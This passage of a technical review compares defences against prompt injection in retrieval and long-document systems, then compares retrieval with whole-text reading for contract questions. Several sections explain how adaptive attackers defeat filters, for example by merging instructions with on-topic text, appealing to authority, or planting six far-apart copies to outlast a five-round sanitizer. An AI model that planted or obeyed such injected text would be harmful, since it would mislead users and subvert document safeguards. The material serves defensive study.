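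The guarantee covers the system's answer, not the actions the model might take while reading. If the model can send email while it reads a passage, it may obey an instruction in it to forward private data before the software combines any answers. A developer would have to switch off such tools during the separate readings.

### When the evidence appears only once

Answering from each passage separately works only if the passages that contain the correct answer outnumber the hostile ones, as Xiang and colleagues point out. This is plausible in a web search, their main example, where many pages give the same fact, but much less so within one contract, which may state its liability cap only once. If the system retrieves ten chunks of that contract, one answer may give the true cap, one may give the attacker's false figure, and the other eight may give no figure at all. If the attacker injected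 text into the liability clause itself, there may be no answer that gives the true cap.

One hostile document can also supply several passages, as De Stefano and colleagues' planted documents did. A guarantee against one hostile passage therefore protects against one hostile document only if the system limits how many passages it takes from each document.

Questions that need two passages cause a different problem, because the model never has both in the same input. Suppose one clause caps liability at €1 million and another removes the cap for data breaches. If someone asks about liability for a data breach, the model may answer "€1 million" from the first clause and "I don't know" from the second.

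The keyword step might combine the two facts, but each appears in only one answer, so a threshold of three would remove both. The software lowers the threshold when few passages produce an answer. Both facts might then meet it, but the attacker's words would too.

RobustRAG can also put several neighbouring passages from the ranking into each group. With groups of two, ten passages produce five answers. If the two clauses are at random places in the ranking, they fall into the same group one time in nine, and even then only one of the five answers can be based on both. With groups of five, the clauses are together four times in nine, but there are only two answers, and one comes from the group with the hostile passage. Putting all ten passages in one group would always keep the clauses together, but it would make RobustRAG the same as the ordinary system.

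Separate answering also takes more computation. With ten passages and the keyword method, the model runs 11 times instead of once, although ten of those runs can happen in parallel.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated model runs by combining passages before the model writes anything. It forms every subset of a fixed size from the retrieved passages, represents each subset as a vector, and looks for the subset at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of all the subsets. If one of ten passages is hostile and each subset contains two passages, 36 of the 45 subsets are clean. With three hostile passages, only 21 are clean, which is no longer a majority. On MS MARCO, with a fifth of the retrieved passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

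This method's guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it limits how far poisoned passages can move the combined vector, without showing that the answer is correct. The answer could still be wrong within that limit, since two passages that differ only in saying "30 days" or "90 days" may have very similar vectors. The limit is an angle equal to three times a radius that the software calculates. Two vectors can never be more than 180 degrees apart, so the limit guarantees nothing once the radius reaches 60 degrees. Tan and colleagues write that they don't assume clean and poisoned passages are strictly separated in vector space, but part of their argument relies on a separability assumption. They designed the method mainly for false passages, not for injected instructions.

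### Keeping only the sentences that fit the question

Phan and colleagues designed their filter, MINE, to remove injected instructions without having to recognise them. It splits the text into sentences, joining very short ones, and keeps those that match the user's question and each other. It is in effect a second search, over sentences instead of chunks. Developers can apply it to retrieved passages or to a whole document.

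For a selection S of sentences and a question q, the filter tries to maximise

score(S) = −½ ln(1 − sim(q, m)²) − α × V(S),

where m is the average direction of the selected sentences' vectors, and V(S) is the average squared distance between those vectors and m. The first term rewards relevance. The researchers call it mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, but under their approximation it depends only on cosine similarity. The second term penalises a selection whose sentences are about different things, and α, which they set to 0.4, determines how much this matters.

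Suppose five relevant sentences each have a similarity of 0.9 to their average. Each sentence's squared distance from the average is 2 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.2, so the penalty is 0.08. Replacing one of them with an unrelated command that has a similarity of 0.3 raises the penalty to about 0.18, ignoring the small change in the average. The command would be worth including only if it raised the selection's similarity to the question from, say, 0.70 to 0.76. A command to write an advertisement would normally lower that similarity.

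There are far too many possible selections to try them all, so the software starts with equal weights for all sentences, adjusts the weights in 20 small steps, and keeps the sentences with the highest weights. In the tests, it kept five sentences from a short passage and 40 from a long one.

The researchers compared this with plain ranking, which keeps the five sentences most similar to the question. The table gives averages over five types of attack on short passages.

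| Defence | Llama 3.1 70B: correct answers | Llama 3.1 70B: attack success | Qwen3 30B: correct answers | Qwen3 30B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 70.5% | 28.8% | 76.5% |
| Plain ranking | 84.3% | 7.64% | 77.8% | 10.61% |
| MINE | 91.9% | 0.55% | 89.8% | 0.46% |

Plain ranking alone prevents about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on both models, so most of the protection comes from discarding text that doesn't fit the question. The penalty for mixed selections prevents most of the rest. Without it, the attack success rate on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.46% to 11.96%. The filter hardly affected accuracy on clean passages, which fell from 92.5% to 92.2% for the 70B model. In the long versions of the same passages, attacks succeeded between 0.4% and 1.6% of the time on the three models.

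An attacker who knew the filter and its settings did much better, using the attack with two disguised passages that also weakened the repeated question. Because the filter keeps or drops each sentence whole, each passage merged the instruction with text on the document's topic into a single unit. On the 70B model, this attack succeeded 4.8% of the time in short passages and 23.2% in long ones, where the model answered only 65.1% of the questions correctly. Even 23.2% is well below the 40% for a repeated question. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, because with long passages the filter also kept 40 sentences instead of five, which left more room for the attacker's text.

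The filter also depends on clear sentence boundaries. Phan and colleagues warn that code and tables can produce pieces too large to separate an injection from the text around it. To filter the output of an agent's tools, they had to split the text at commas as well, keep up to 80% of the pieces instead of a fixed number, and keep them in their original order. With these changes, attacks on the 70B model succeeded in 2.1% of valid responses instead of 96.5%, but the share of valid responses fell from 98.8% to 90.2%.

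### Requests that give the filter little to select by

The published tests of MINE used specific questions and tool calls. If the purchasing manager asks about the liability cap, most of the contract is irrelevant and the filter can safely drop it. If the manager asks for a summary or a review of the whole contract, the filter has the same problem as an ordinary search. Every clause is relevant, but none closely resembles the request, so small differences in wording determine which sentences the filter keeps.

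The fixed number of sentences makes this worse. At an average of 25 tokens per sentence, the contract has 480 sentences, and the filter would keep 40 of them, about 8%. Because the filter selects for similar sentences, it could keep several versions of the same standard clause and leave out the unusual terms a reviewer most needs. A developer could raise the number, but a filter that keeps 400 of 480 sentences is much more likely to keep the injected ones.

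The supplier's injected text would probably pass this selection, as it would an ordinary search, because it mentions both summaries and liability. Phan and colleagues mostly tested injected requests for something unrelated, such as an advertisement, and these are easier to separate by subject.

### Running a detector on each segment

A detector is a separate model or program that judges whether a text contains an injected instruction. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on whole documents, and most either flagged many clean documents or missed many of the attacks. An obvious remedy is to run the detector on one segment at a time and flag the document if any segment seems to contain an injected instruction. The injected text makes up a larger share of a segment than of the whole document, which should make it easier to detect.

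Every extra segment is another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags a clean segment with probability p, and its errors are independent, it flags a clean document of n segments with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 12,000-token contract has 24 segments of up to 512 tokens. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean segments, it flags 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%, of clean contracts. In a collection of ten thousand clean contracts, staff would have to check about 2,100 false alarms. To flag only 1% of clean contracts, the detector could wrongly flag only one clean segment in 2,400.

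| Segment size (tokens) | Segments in the contract | Clean contracts flagged | Injected share of a segment with the whole 200-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 2,048 | 6 | 6% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 12 | 11% | 20% |
| 512 | 24 | 21% | 39% |
| 256 | 47 | 38% | 78% |
| 128 | 94 | 61% | Does not fit |

The table assumes the same 1% error rate at every segment size, which a real detector is unlikely to have. A real detector's errors probably aren't independent either. If it mistakes legal commands such as "the supplier shall notify" for injected instructions, it may flag several segments of one contract and none of another. It would then flag fewer than 21% of clean contracts overall, but it might flag the same kind of contract nearly every time.

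Cutting a document into segments can also split the injected text between two of them, so the detector has to recognise it from only a part. Overlapping the 512-token segments by 200 tokens prevents this for the supplier's passage, but raises the number of segments to 38 and the share of clean contracts flagged to 32%.

Liu and colleagues split their long documents into segments of different sizes and flagged a document if the detector flagged any of its segments. With most detectors, smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. A developer can therefore use segment size to choose which error to reduce, but no detector had acceptably low rates of both errors at any size tested.

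The damage from a false alarm depends on what the software does with the flagged text. If it rejects the whole document, the manager can't use the contract. If it removes only the flagged segment, 96% of the contract remains, but the missing 512 tokens may include the liability cap, and the manager may never know. In Phan and colleagues' tests, a detector trained on labelled attacks stopped their adaptive attack every time. But the 70B model answered only 6% of the short questions and 23% of the long ones correctly, because the detector also discarded the text needed for the answer.

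Checking many segments can also be slow. Geng and colleagues measured PromptLocate, which searches a flagged document segment by segment for the injected text. On clean inputs, the system took an average of 761 seconds to respond, compared with under ten seconds without a defence. The detector it relied on flagged every clean document, so PromptLocate also removed harmless text. When the model had to match a summary to one of 30 paragraphs, its accuracy without any attack fell from 100% to 27%.

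### Removing instructions from the whole text

Geng and colleagues designed their own defence, PISanitizer, to handle long inputs without splitting them. It first gives the whole document to a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and prompts it to follow any instructions in the text. The small model produces only one token, and the software checks which parts of the document received the most attention during that step, because an instruction that the model is following should receive unusually high attention.

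The attention score of token i is

aᵢ = max over layers l of (1/H) × Σₕ wᵢ(l, h),

where wᵢ(l, h) is the weight that attention head h in layer l gives to the token, and H is the number of heads in a layer. The software averages the weights within each layer and takes the highest of these averages, so a strong signal in one layer doesn't disappear among weak ones. It smooths the scores along the text, groups nearby peaks, and deletes the group with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. It repeats the process up to five times, in case there are several injections, and passes the remaining text to the main model.

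This makes the attacker's task harder, because an instruction that models readily follow is also easier for the software to find. The method doesn't use the user's question, so requests for summaries don't interfere with it as they do with a relevance filter.

The researchers tested PISanitizer on six sets of tasks with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, including summaries of government reports. With Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, an attack that combines several handwritten tricks succeeded on 97% of the reports without the defence and on none with it. The defence also returned the summaries to their normal quality. None of the six types of attack succeeded more than 4% of the time against the defence on any set of tasks. PISanitizer removed an average of less than one token from clean documents, and it took about 1.8 seconds to clean an input of several thousand tokens.

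Geng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. They repeated the injected text three times, told the small model to ignore its instruction, put filler between the injected words to break up the peaks, and optimised the text to attract less attention. None of these attacks succeeded more than 4% of the time. With 100 cases per test, a 4% result is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 10%.

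These tests didn't cover an attack that might exploit the limit of five rounds. Each round deletes one group of neighbouring tokens, so if an attacker puts six copies of an instruction far apart in a contract, at least one should remain. A developer could allow more rounds, but the defence would take longer. The defence also looks for text that a model treats as an instruction, so it may miss a forged notice that only states the wrong payment deadline. In documents full of legitimate instructions, such as manuals or emails with requests, it could delete text that belongs there, and the six sets contained few of these documents.

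All these results come from the defence's own developers, and PromptLocate's record is a reason for caution. No attack succeeded against PromptLocate more than 7% of the time in Geng and colleagues' tests, but the appeal to authority in Liu and colleagues' tests succeeded 45% of the time on average. A developer who wants to use PISanitizer on contracts should therefore test it against appeals to authority first.

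## How each way of reading gets ordinary questions wrong

A purchasing manager can get a wrong answer about a contract even when it contains no injected text. The likely cause depends on how the system reads the contract and how much of it is needed to answer the question. "What is the supplier's maximum liability?" is a local question, because one passage can answer it. "What deadlines does this contract set for us?" is a global question, because any clause may contain a deadline, and no one can be sure the list is complete without reading all 30 pages. Retrieval suits local questions if the search finds the passage and the passage makes sense on its own.

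### When the search misses the passage

Suppose the manager asks about "maximum liability", but the contract says the supplier's "aggregate obligation to indemnify shall not exceed" a certain sum. The two phrases have no words in common, so a keyword search won't match them. A vector search may match them by meaning, but the clause still has to outrank other clauses about insurance, damages and risk.

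Passing more chunks to the model makes a miss less likely. But a search that returns more of the relevant passages usually returns more irrelevant ones too, and the model may base its answer on those (see the review *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* by Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

A miss does less harm if the model declines to answer. In *Adaptive Chunking*, De Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero (2026) told GPT-4.1 to do this when the ten chunks it received were not enough. With a common splitter at its default settings, the system answered 49 of 99 questions about 33 legal, technical and social science documents. With a splitting method chosen automatically to suit each document, it answered 65. The search and the model were the same, so the improvement came from the chunks. Even then, the system declined a third of the questions, although GPT-4.1 had written all of them from extracts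 of the same documents.

### Questions that need several passages

If a question needs three passages and the search has a 90% chance of finding each, it has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of finding all three, assuming independence. Without that assumption, the chance can be anywhere from 70%, if the search never misses more than one passage at a time, to 90%, if it always finds all three or none.

The search is less likely to find every passage it needs when one of them doesn't resemble the question. Suppose clause 14 limits liability to "the Annual Charges", and a table in Schedule 3 lists those charges. If the manager asks for the limit in euros, the search will probably find clause 14 but miss the table, because the table doesn't mention liability. The system would have to read clause 14 and then search for the charges. According to Wang and colleagues, traditional systems treat the question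 as a single unit, while newer ones use agents that break it into steps and search for each.

Finding part of the evidence is often not enough to answer a question correctly. *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026) tested search in long archives. One configuration found some evidence for 96.6% of the questions but only about 39% of the core evidence, and it answered 60.7% of the questions correctly. The model answered just 69.7% correctly when it received exactly the right evidence, so retrieval was not the only problem. The percentages fit a test of 89 questions, which would make the gap between 60.7% and 69.7% only eight questions.

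### Chunks that lose their meaning

The search can also return the right passage without the words that explain it. *Reconstructing Context* (Merola and Singh, 2025) gives the example of a chunk that reports 3% revenue growth over the previous quarter without naming the company or the quarter. Contracts contain many such passages, because they define terms like "the Supplier" once and use them throughout.

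De Moura Júnior and colleagues measured how often splitting a document into chunks separates a pronoun from the name it refers to. Five-sentence chunks, which averaged 146 tokens, kept 86% of these pairs together, while chunks of up to 1,100 tokens from the researchers' own splitter kept 99%. The five-sentence chunks also broke up 38% of the paragraphs, tables and other blocks in the documents.

Contextual retrieval, which Anthropic introduced in September 2024, adds the missing information to each chunk before indexing. A language model receives the whole document and one chunk, then writes a short description of where the chunk belongs. For clause 14, the description might name the two companies and say that Schedule 3 lists the Annual Charges. The software puts the description in front of the chunk, so both the search and the model that answers the question can use it. To describe all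 31 chunks of the contract, the model would process about 372,000 tokens, unless the service can reuse its work on the contract between requests.

Late chunking changes only the vectors. An embedding model can compute a vector for each token and then average them,

v(c) = (1/n) × Σᵢ hᵢ,

where the sum runs over the n tokens in chunk c, and hᵢ is the vector of token i. Normally the software cuts the document first, so each hᵢ depends only on the text of its own chunk. In late chunking, the embedding model processes the whole document before the software divides the token vectors into chunks. The vector for "Annual Charges" in clause 14 can then reflect a definition on page 2. This may help the search find the clause, but the language model still receives the clause without the definition. The contract is also too long for some embedding models, including Jina-V3, one of those that Merola and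 Singh tested.

In April 2025, Merola and Singh compared the two methods on 50 questions and about 300 medical documents. They scored the methods from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant documents appeared near the top of the first five results. The table gives the scores with Jina-V3 and fixed-size chunks.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chunks | 0.303 |
| Ordinary chunks, with keyword search and reranker | 0.289 |
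| Late chunking | 0.309 |
| Chunks with descriptions | 0.312 |
| Chunks with descriptions, keyword search and reranker | 0.317 |

The researchers conclude that contextual retrieval did better, by 0.317 to 0.309. But only contextual retrieval had a keyword search and a reranker, and without them its lead shrinks to 0.003. The test had 50 questions, so neither gap is good evidence that one method is better. A small, compressed model wrote the descriptions, and a stronger one might have helped more. The gain was larger with an older embedding model, where descriptions alone raised the score from 0.206 to 0.232, and adding the keyword search and reranker raised it to 0.288.

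Late chunking gave mixed results in larger tests. It raised the score slightly with the embedding model Jina-V3, from 0.374 to 0.380, but lowered it from 0.246 to 0.070 with BGE-M3. Neither method clearly improved the final answers in the study's question-answering test. That test used MS MARCO, whose short passages have little surrounding text, so it is weak evidence about 30-page contracts.

### How to cut, and how much to pass on

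In January 2026, Bennani tested chunk settings on Natural Questions, using Wikipedia as the collection. The system searched with SPLADE, a keyword-like method in which a model also adds related terms, and had no reranker. Ministral 8B, a small model from 2024, generated the answers. The study varied the chunk size from 50 to 500 tokens and the total text passed to the model from 500 to 10,000 tokens.

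Bennani mainly recommends chunks of 150 to 300 tokens made of whole sentences, which did better than chunks cut at a fixed number of tokens. With up to about 5,000 tokens of context, they also did as well as a method that takes more computation and merges neighbouring sentences with similar meanings. Bennani advises against overlap, since a 20% overlap makes the index a quarter larger with no benefit.

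Bennani also advises passing on about 2,500 tokens for factual questions and warns of a "context cliff" beyond that. But at 10,000 tokens, the answers were only 4% to 5% less similar to the reference answers. The extra context also helped the model answer more questions. It declined about 30% of them with 500 tokens and 11% with 10,000.

Five chunks of the contract are almost exactly the recommended amount. But Bennani notes that the best amount depends on the model, and the study recommends testing legal documents separately. The results from de Moura Júnior and colleagues are a reason to do so. In a collection of 33 documents, 16 of them legal texts, their five-sentence chunks had the lowest average score of nine methods across five measures of chunk quality. They didn't test whether those chunks led to worse answers.

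### Evidence in the middle of a long text

A model that reads the whole contract avoids these errors, but it may not use every part of the text equally well. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study that gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when that document was in the middle.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and reports a similar test on newer models. The test used 20 documents and 500 questions per language, with the document containing the answer placed in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Two points are about ten questions in 500, so chance could explain much of the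 gap for the larger models. But most models did best with the answer at the beginning or end, which suggests a small effect remains. The gap can be larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

When a model needs a single fact from the middle of a set of unrelated documents, the loss of accuracy has shrunk from about twenty points to about two. Training on long texts is one likely reason. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that more of this training reduced the loss in one model, Hunyuan-A13B.

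The improvement doesn't extend to every task. In *MGAL* (2026), a set of tests in several languages, accuracy on tasks about words and paragraphs was still lowest when the answer was in the middle. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues found much larger losses when they put a maths problem in the middle of other text instead of at the end. With 64,000 tokens of solved problems around it, three of four newer models stayed within four points of their accuracy with the problem at the end, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. With unanswered problems around it, all four lost between 16 and 56 points across the lengths tested. Each result comes from only 50 problems.

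This test is harder than asking about a contract because it hides the question among similar ones, so the model may not know which to answer. When the researchers added a copy of the problem at the end of 8,000-token inputs, all nine models came within four points of their normal accuracy. Repeating the user's question after the document weakened many injected instructions, and this result suggests it can also help with documents that contain none.

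### Passages that compete with the right one

Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with randomly chosen documents, which are easy to tell apart from the right one. The clauses of a contract resemble each other much more. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five small models to see how much this resemblance matters. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code.

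Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens when the surrounding text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. When the surrounding text was sentences about other codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in inputs of 8,000 tokens or more. Liu concludes that competing text, not length, lowers accuracy.

But some of those sentences gave a different code for the same river, and nothing in the text marked either code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 25% to 52% when there was at least one. Sentences that only looked similar therefore did almost no harm in short inputs. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so we can't tell from this study whether similar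 clauses would mislead a model in a 12,000-token contract.

Company files do contain real contradictions. A contract with two amendments may have three payment deadlines, and the model has to work out which one applies. Reasoning before answering seems to help. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in its reasoning mode, and in 38% of them the ordinary mode had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. Retrieval can make such errors harder to notice. If the search returns the original deadline without the amendments, the model has no sign that the deadline has changed.

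### Losses from length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that models perform worse on long inputs even when they can find everything they need. The researchers put an exam problem at the start of the input, the question and its possible answers at the end, and unrelated essays in between. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Models also did worse when the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, or hid the filler from the model while keeping the same distance between problem and question.

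Larger models mostly lost fewer points to the blank spaces. With 30,000 of them, GPT-4o lost no more than seven points on any of four kinds of task, and a Gemini model lost no more than four. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on the exam questions but at most six on the other tasks.

Liu disputes the test with hidden filler because hiding the filler leaves a gap in the position numbers that never occurs in training. In the secret-code task, hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Blank spaces are also a poor substitute for real text. On exam questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, but blank spaces lowered it to 36.0%.

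The result with essays is harder to dismiss, because the filler was ordinary, visible text. Liu didn't test exam questions with visible filler beyond 4,096 tokens. Length alone therefore seems to do little harm when a model only has to find a fact, but it may still do harm when the model has to reason from that fact. Du and colleagues suggest asking the model to quote the relevant evidence, then answer from the quotation, which improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on a standard set of long-input tests.

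The most extensive measurements of recent frontier models are in *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. The table shows average scores out of 100 for finding facts, combining facts from different places and reasoning in several steps.

| Model | Inputs up to 128,000 tokens | Inputs up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
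| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 |

The averages give more weight to longer inputs, and about half the weight in the last column falls on lengths above 512,000 tokens. Finding facts was among the abilities that declined most, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's score falling from 85.0 to 49.7. If an input was too long for a model, the researchers removed the middle, so missing text accounts for part of the weaker models' decline. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

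The 12,000-token contract is near the bottom of this range, so a current model should lose little accuracy on it because of length. The same can't be assumed for a case file of 500,000 tokens. Accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several models did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but accuracy fell sharply as the tasks got harder.

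### Questions about the whole contract

Suppose the contract sets 12 deadlines for the buyer, each in a different chunk. A system that passes only five chunks to the model can list at most five deadlines, however good its search is. The list may look complete, and the manager can't tell from it that at least seven deadlines are missing.

A model with the whole contract can find all 12 deadlines, but it may miss some. If it notices each one with probability 0.97, independently of the others, its list is complete only 69% of the time. A model that is almost perfect on local questions can therefore still get many global ones wrong.

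Questions about something the contract doesn't contain are global too. If the manager asks about the penalty for late delivery and the contract has none, confirming that requires the full text. When a retrieval system finds no penalty clause in its five chunks, one could still exist elsewhere in the contract, so the system should answer "I don't know."

A model with the full text may invent a penalty instead. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) included questions about things that were not in the documents. Llama 3.3 70B made up answers to 42% of them with 32,000 tokens of text and 54% with 128,000. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3% to 12%. Across all questions, 26 models lost a median of 10.4 points of accuracy when the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one model lost nothing. Many of these models are older than those in *ATLAS*.

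Summaries are probably the most common global request, but good evidence about them is scarcer. Huang and colleagues left summaries out of their tests because they found no reliable way to score long ones automatically. Counting shared words measures quality poorly, and scores from a language model depend on which version is used. A developer who wants to know whether a system's contract summaries leave out important terms will have to compare some of them with the contracts by hand.

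## Direct comparisons, costs and systems that combine both

Both ways of reading a contract lead to errors, so the purchasing manager's company needs to know which leads to fewer and how their costs compare. In recent tests, strong models usually did better with the whole text when it fitted in the context window. Retrieval is much cheaper per question, so many developers combine the two. But a combined system may give the model injected text that its retrieval step had left out.

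### The same questions with both methods

In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on safety questions about three workshop machines: a manual mill, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm. The whole-text version put all three manuals into every input, which came to about 248,000 tokens. The retrieval version searched the manuals by meaning, and its inputs averaged about 8,400 tokens. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered 162 questions with each method, and GPT-5 Pro checked their answers against expert-approved ones.

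The whole-text answer was right in 73.1% of the 324 pairs of answers, and the retrieval answer in 65.4%. A third version that searched by keyword was right 60.8% of the time. In 52 pairs only the whole-text answer was right, and in 27 only the retrieval answer was, so both were right in 185 pairs and neither in 60. A system that always picked the better method for each question would have been right 81.5% of the time. Some of that gain would be luck, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, but the gain shows why combining the two methods is attractive.

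The researchers give a p-value of 0.005 for the difference, which somewhat overstates the evidence because their test treats the 324 pairs as independent, although each question appears twice, once for each model. Still, whole text led by 8.6 points with the larger model and 6.8 with the smaller one. The scoring also penalised some sensible answers. If the manuals didn't contain the expected answer, the judge marked a model wrong for saying so.

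In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models. For each question about a research paper, they mixed the paper with ten others. The model received either all 11 papers or the three paragraphs that a search ranked highest. All five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored higher with the whole text, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so the gap was about two to five questions. In a larger test of 200 questions, three open models also scored higher with the whole text, by 0.07 to 0.24.

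This was a hard test for retrieval, partly because the system retrieved only three paragraphs. The questions also identified the paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title, and most of the paper's paragraphs contain neither. A company would have the same problem if an employee asked about a supplier by name and the name appeared only on the contract's first page.

The same study also used questions that needed two to four facts from different news articles. With ten chunks, the search found at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of 50 questions correctly from those chunks, and 86% when it received all the necessary articles along with 20 others. As Banerjee and colleagues point out, the comparison favors the whole-text version, which started with the right articles, while the search had to find the facts among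 609. Ten thousand contracts wouldn't fit in one input, so a search or a person would first have to choose which ones to include.

### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Comparisons of the two methods in 2024 produced conflicting results, which Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) describe in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*. Peng Xu and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B did as well with retrieval and a 4,000-token window as with the full document and a 16,000-token window. Zhuowan Li and colleagues used a stronger model and got better results with the full document. Tan Yu and colleagues then put the retrieved passages back in their original order and found that retrieval did better.

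*Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a clear effect of model strength by testing models of different sizes on a set of questions called LaRA. The table shows average scores from 0 to 4 with the models' reasoning mode off. The last two columns show Self-Route, a combined method that tries retrieval first and gives the model the full text if it responds that it can't answer.

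| Model | Whole text | Retrieval | Self-Route | Questions for which Self-Route read the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.13 | 2.70 | 2.22 | 33.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.89 | 3.08 | 2.81 | 24.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.98 | 3.13 | 3.04 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.46 | 3.32 | 3.39 | 41.1% |

The three smaller models did better with retrieval and the two larger ones with the whole text. The extra text seems to hurt a small model more than having all the evidence helps it.

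Small differences between the methods may not be reproduced in another laboratory. On LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B answered 40% correctly with the whole text in reasoning mode and 36% with retrieval in ordinary mode. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, tested the same model on the same questions, also with reasoning only for the whole text, but retrieval scored higher, at 34.6% against 33.0%. The two whole-text results differ by seven points, more than the gap between the methods in either study.

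Yu and colleagues' main result is that training can improve whole-text reading. They rewarded a model for quoting relevant passages from the document while it reasoned, and the 8B version scored 36.2%, slightly better than the standard model with retrieval. The two models also differed in training, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reading method.

### How much text to retrieve, and in what order

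Laitenberger and colleagues tested whether complicated retrieval systems are still worth building. Their simple method cuts a document into chunks of up to 100 tokens, selects the best matches until it reaches a token limit, and puts them back in document order. They compared it with a version that leaves the chunks in order of rank, and with RAPTOR, which groups chunks, summarises each group, then summarises the summaries, and searches both the chunks and the summaries. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on 229 multiple-choice questions about documents that averaged 184,000 tokens.

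| Token limit | Order of rank | Document order | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| 5,000 | 82.6% | 85.9% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 30,000 | 87.8% | 93.1% | 85.0% |
| 40,000 | 86.6% | 91.9% | 85.9% |

The order of the passages made no clear difference with 1,500 tokens, but with 30,000, putting them in document order improved results by more than five points. Many passages retrieved from one document amount to a shortened version of it, which is harder to follow when shuffled. ReadAgent, a system that summarizes each page and then chooses pages to reread, scored 90.3% using 86,000 tokens per question, while the simple method came close to that score with 10,000.

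On shorter documents of about 5,800 tokens, GPT-4o answered 91.2% of the questions correctly with the full text and 84.8% with 1,500 tokens of retrieved text in document order. That is about a quarter of the text, close to the fifth of the contract that five chunks contain. Developers who want to close such a gap may gain more from a higher token limit than from a more elaborate pipeline. *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025) used software to search 46,080 possible pipelines, trying about a hundred per subject. The best it found beat a plain pipeline by only 3.8% on average.

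Putting the retrieved pieces in document order also helps an attacker, because it can rejoin an injected instruction that was split between pieces. With a limit of 30,000 tokens, the system would select every piece of the 12,000-token contract and rebuild the whole document, including the instruction.

### What a question about the contract costs

In the comparison by Hamilton and colleagues, an average question cost $0.0045 with retrieval by meaning and $0.118 with the whole text, about 26 times as much. Each additional correct answer from using the whole text cost about $1.47. That is expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but a small cost if a wrong answer could injure a machine operator.

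The contract is much shorter than three machine manuals, so the cost difference is smaller. In May 2026, GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. For a thousand questions, the document text would cost $9.00 if the model received all 12,000 tokens of the contract each time, compared with $1.92 if it received five 512-token chunks. Answers of 300 tokens each would add $1.35 to both totals, so using the full text would cost 3.2 times as much as retrieval, rather than 4.7 times for the document text alone. With GPT-5.4 nano, at $0.20 per million input tokens, the document text would cost $2.40 for the full contract and $0.51 for the chunks.

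Indexing the contract for search adds only about three hundredths of a cent to the cost. The 31 overlapping chunks contain 15,840 tokens, and the embedding model that Hamilton and colleagues used costs $0.02 per million tokens.

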